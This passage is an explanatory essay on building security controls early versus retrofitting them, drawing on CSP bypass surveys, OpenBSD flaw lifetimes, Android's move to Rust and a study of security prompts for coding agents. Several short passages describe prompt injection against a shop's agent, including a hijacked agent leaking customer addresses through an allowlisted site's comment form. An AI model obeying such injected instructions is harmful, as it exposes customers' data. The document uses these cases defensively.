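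The size of the multiple matters most for controls that a team may never need. Suppose a control takes one day to build early and *k* days to build late, and there is a probability *q* that the team will turn out to need it. Waiting then costs *q* × *k* days on average, so building early takes less work if

*q* × *k* > 1.

If adding a control late takes 100 times as much work as adding it early, early work saves time on average even when the team has only a 2% chance of needing the control, but with a multiple of 2 the chance has to be above 50%. The shop might drop its refund tool after a month, so a low multiple would be a reason to postpone elaborate refund rules. It would certainly need a separate database account for the agent, so even a multiple slightly above 1 favours setting that up early. The formula counts only working time, and an agent that refunds every order before the control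 is added could cost the shop far more than building the control early or late.

### Adding a browser defence to finished websites

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a large-scale example of a security control added later. Browsers began supporting it around 2011, when many websites already existed. It protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into someone else's web page, for instance through a comment box. The website sends the browser a policy, traditionally a list of the sites that scripts may come from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else.

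Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, extracted the Content Security Policies from a Google index of about 100 billion pages and automatically checked whether an attacker who had found a scripting flaw could bypass each one.

| Policies | Number | Share an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Active and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
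| As above, without the most obvious loopholes | 2,437 | 51.05% |

The most common reason was a setting that permits scripts written directly into the page, which 87.63% of the policies in the middle row used. Attackers' scripts are usually written into the page, but so are many of a site's own scripts, and moving those elsewhere can mean rewriting large parts of the site. Owners who switched the setting on kept their site working but lost nearly all the protection. The shop's developer would get the same result by copying the old password's permissions to every new account.

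The stricter policies mostly failed because of the sites they trusted. A trusted site might host a code library that an attacker can use to run commands, or a service that lets the requester choose part of the script it returns. The median policy trusted 12 sites, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of policies that trusted that many.

They also describe a retrofit that went better. In February 2015, Google added a policy with a list of trusted sources to Google Maps Activities, a web application with 4 million monthly users. The team had to make five major changes to the policy that year. The list grew to 15 entries, at least one of which an attacker could exploit. Google then switched to nonces, random single-use codes that the server attaches to each legitimate script. An attacker can't guess the code, so the browser won't run an injected script. The switch needed no rewriting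 because the application's scripts already carried nonces. When the paper was written, the team had not had to change the policy since the switch.

Both versions were added late to the same application, so the type of control can explain why one was so much easier to maintain and harder to bypass, but timing can't. This is one case, reported by the company that designed part of the new method, and it doesn't include counts of attacks before and after. The large survey doesn't separate old websites from ones that had CSP from the start, so it's unclear how much of the 94.72% was due to adding CSP late. A bypass is useful to attackers only where a site also has a scripting flaw, so the figure isn't the share of sites they could break into.

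The difficulties persisted. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 highly ranked domains and documented a long struggle to introduce CSP. Even allowlists that looked secure could fail if they contained an expired or misspelt domain that an attacker could register.

Lists cause the same problem for agents. An agent may be allowed to connect only to sites on a list, but data could leak through any of them. If the shop permits a delivery company's site that has a public comment form, a hijacked agent could post customers' addresses there.

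Nonces only partly carry over to language models. A browser blocks every unmarked script, but a language model may follow an instruction in text that the developer has marked as untrusted, as the models in Dong and colleagues' study did. The shop can use signed requests at a gateway, where ordinary code checks the signature, but it can't get the same guarantee by putting a code next to each trusted sentence in a prompt.

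### How long old flaws lasted in OpenBSD

A team can also release software first and fix flaws as people find them. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined how this worked for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long given priority to security. The developers had audited its security extensively before the study period, so this is close to a best case.

The researchers collected the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one back through the code to the version that introduced it. They called a flaw foundational if it was already in the version released in May 1998.

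Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were foundational, meaning they were already in the code in 1998. The old code doesn't seem to have been worse than the new, because it also made up 61% of the last version. Even with attentive developers, the foundational flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

The rate did fall, as the study's counts add up to 39 foundational flaws in the first period of about two and a half years, 33 in the second and 15 in the third. The code may have been running out of flaws, but fewer reports could also come from less searching, and Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking or how skilled they were.

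They were responding to Rescorla, who couldn't rule out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, patching would do little to make the software safer. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both became more secure with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. The longer record therefore supports patching, provided it continues for years.

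For agents, the OpenBSD results apply best to the ordinary code around the model. For example, a bug that lets the refund tool issue a second refund is an ordinary software flaw, and it is gone once someone finds it and a developer fixes it. The shop should also expect code from its first week to make up much of the system years later.

Repairs gradually reduced the number of original flaws in OpenBSD, but the same can't be assumed for a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, which has no known complete fix. An attacker can reword any email that the shop learns to block, so fixing successful attacks doesn't steadily reduce the number that remain. The shop can still permanently remove access that a successful attack would exploit, such as the permission to delete orders.

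### Safer new code in Android

Google took a middle course with Android, its phone operating system, by starting to write new code in Rust, a newer programming language, and leaving most of the old code in place. Much of Android is written in C and C++, older languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Attackers can often use such memory-safety flaws to take control of a device. Rust rules out most of these flaws when a developer builds the program.

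Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than three-quarters, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Since their number also fell, the smaller share is not just the result of other flaws becoming more common.

Safer new code can reduce the total number of flaws even when the old code is still there, because developers keep fixing old flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and each year developers fix a fifth of them while new code adds 200. The total stays at 1,000. If the new code adds none, about 328 remain after five years (1,000 × 0.8^5), with no extra effort on the old code.

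Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ in Android, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, and Google caught that flaw before release. Even if five or six flaws would have been typical, the density would be only about one per million lines. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the older C and C++ code. In OpenBSD, half of the foundational flaws took more than two and a half years to find, so some of the flaws in the Rust code may still be undiscovered. But age alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

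The safer code apparently didn't slow developers down. Compared with C++ changes, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and Google withdrew medium and large ones about a quarter as often. These are Google's own figures, and it didn't assign work to the languages at random, so some of the gap could come from which projects used Rust. Google also kept adding other defences, so Rust may not account for the whole fall in vulnerabilities. One of those defences, a safer memory allocator, would have stopped attackers from exploiting the one Rust flaw.

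A team with an agent already in use could copy this approach by giving every new tool its own credential and a narrow interface, even if the old tools had to wait. This would stop the problem from growing and be far easier than rebuilding everything at once.

However, it would protect an agent less than it protected Android. An attacker has to find a memory flaw before using it, but the shop's old database tool runs any query by design. The agent can also choose that tool at any time, no matter how carefully the developer built the new ones. The shop should therefore replace its broadest old tools first rather than wait for them to fall out of use.

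### A security instruction at the start

All this evidence concerns software that people wrote. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested applications built entirely by two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. He wrote 100 descriptions of web applications, and each agent built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph asking for security protections such as hashed passwords, secure cookies and access limits for each user. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

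| | Plain description | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages, total | 198 | 344 |

Andročec measured 35% fewer reported findings with the paragraph (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%), after adjusting for the agent, programming language and application complexity. Most of the reduction was in problems with basic settings, such as missing security headers, and nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the findings. The reduction was around 40% for simpler applications and 26% to 30% for more complex ones, though the study couldn't establish that this difference was real.

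The paragraph also made the agents install about twice as many outside packages, which explains the extra warnings in the last row. Some of the packages served no purpose. Among 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of the versions without it. All the warnings that came only from newly added packages traced back to three of those packages. Twelve applications that used alternatives to these three had no high-severity warnings, so it might help to tell agents which package to use as well as which protection to add. Andročec noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test it.

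For someone building an agent, the experiment supports stating security requirements before a coding assistant writes any code. But none of the applications in the experiment were agents, and a general paragraph about passwords and cookies wouldn't lead the assistant to add a control such as a daily refund limit.

The experiment also had no group that received the security instruction later, so it can't show that the early instruction worked better than a late one. Andročec contrasts his result with a benchmark in which agents added features to existing open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. He suggests that an instruction helps most when an agent is still choosing the defaults. This is reasonable, but the two studies used different tasks and measured security differently.

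A researcher could easily test the effect of adding security instructions late. They would give each of the 200 existing applications built from plain descriptions back to the same coding agent with the same security paragraph, then repeat the scans. This might take about a day, since building all 400 applications took 27.8 hours of agent time. If the late versions had as few findings as the early ones, the order of the instructions would matter little for a fresh application. The test would still leave out the users and other programs that make a real retrofit harder.
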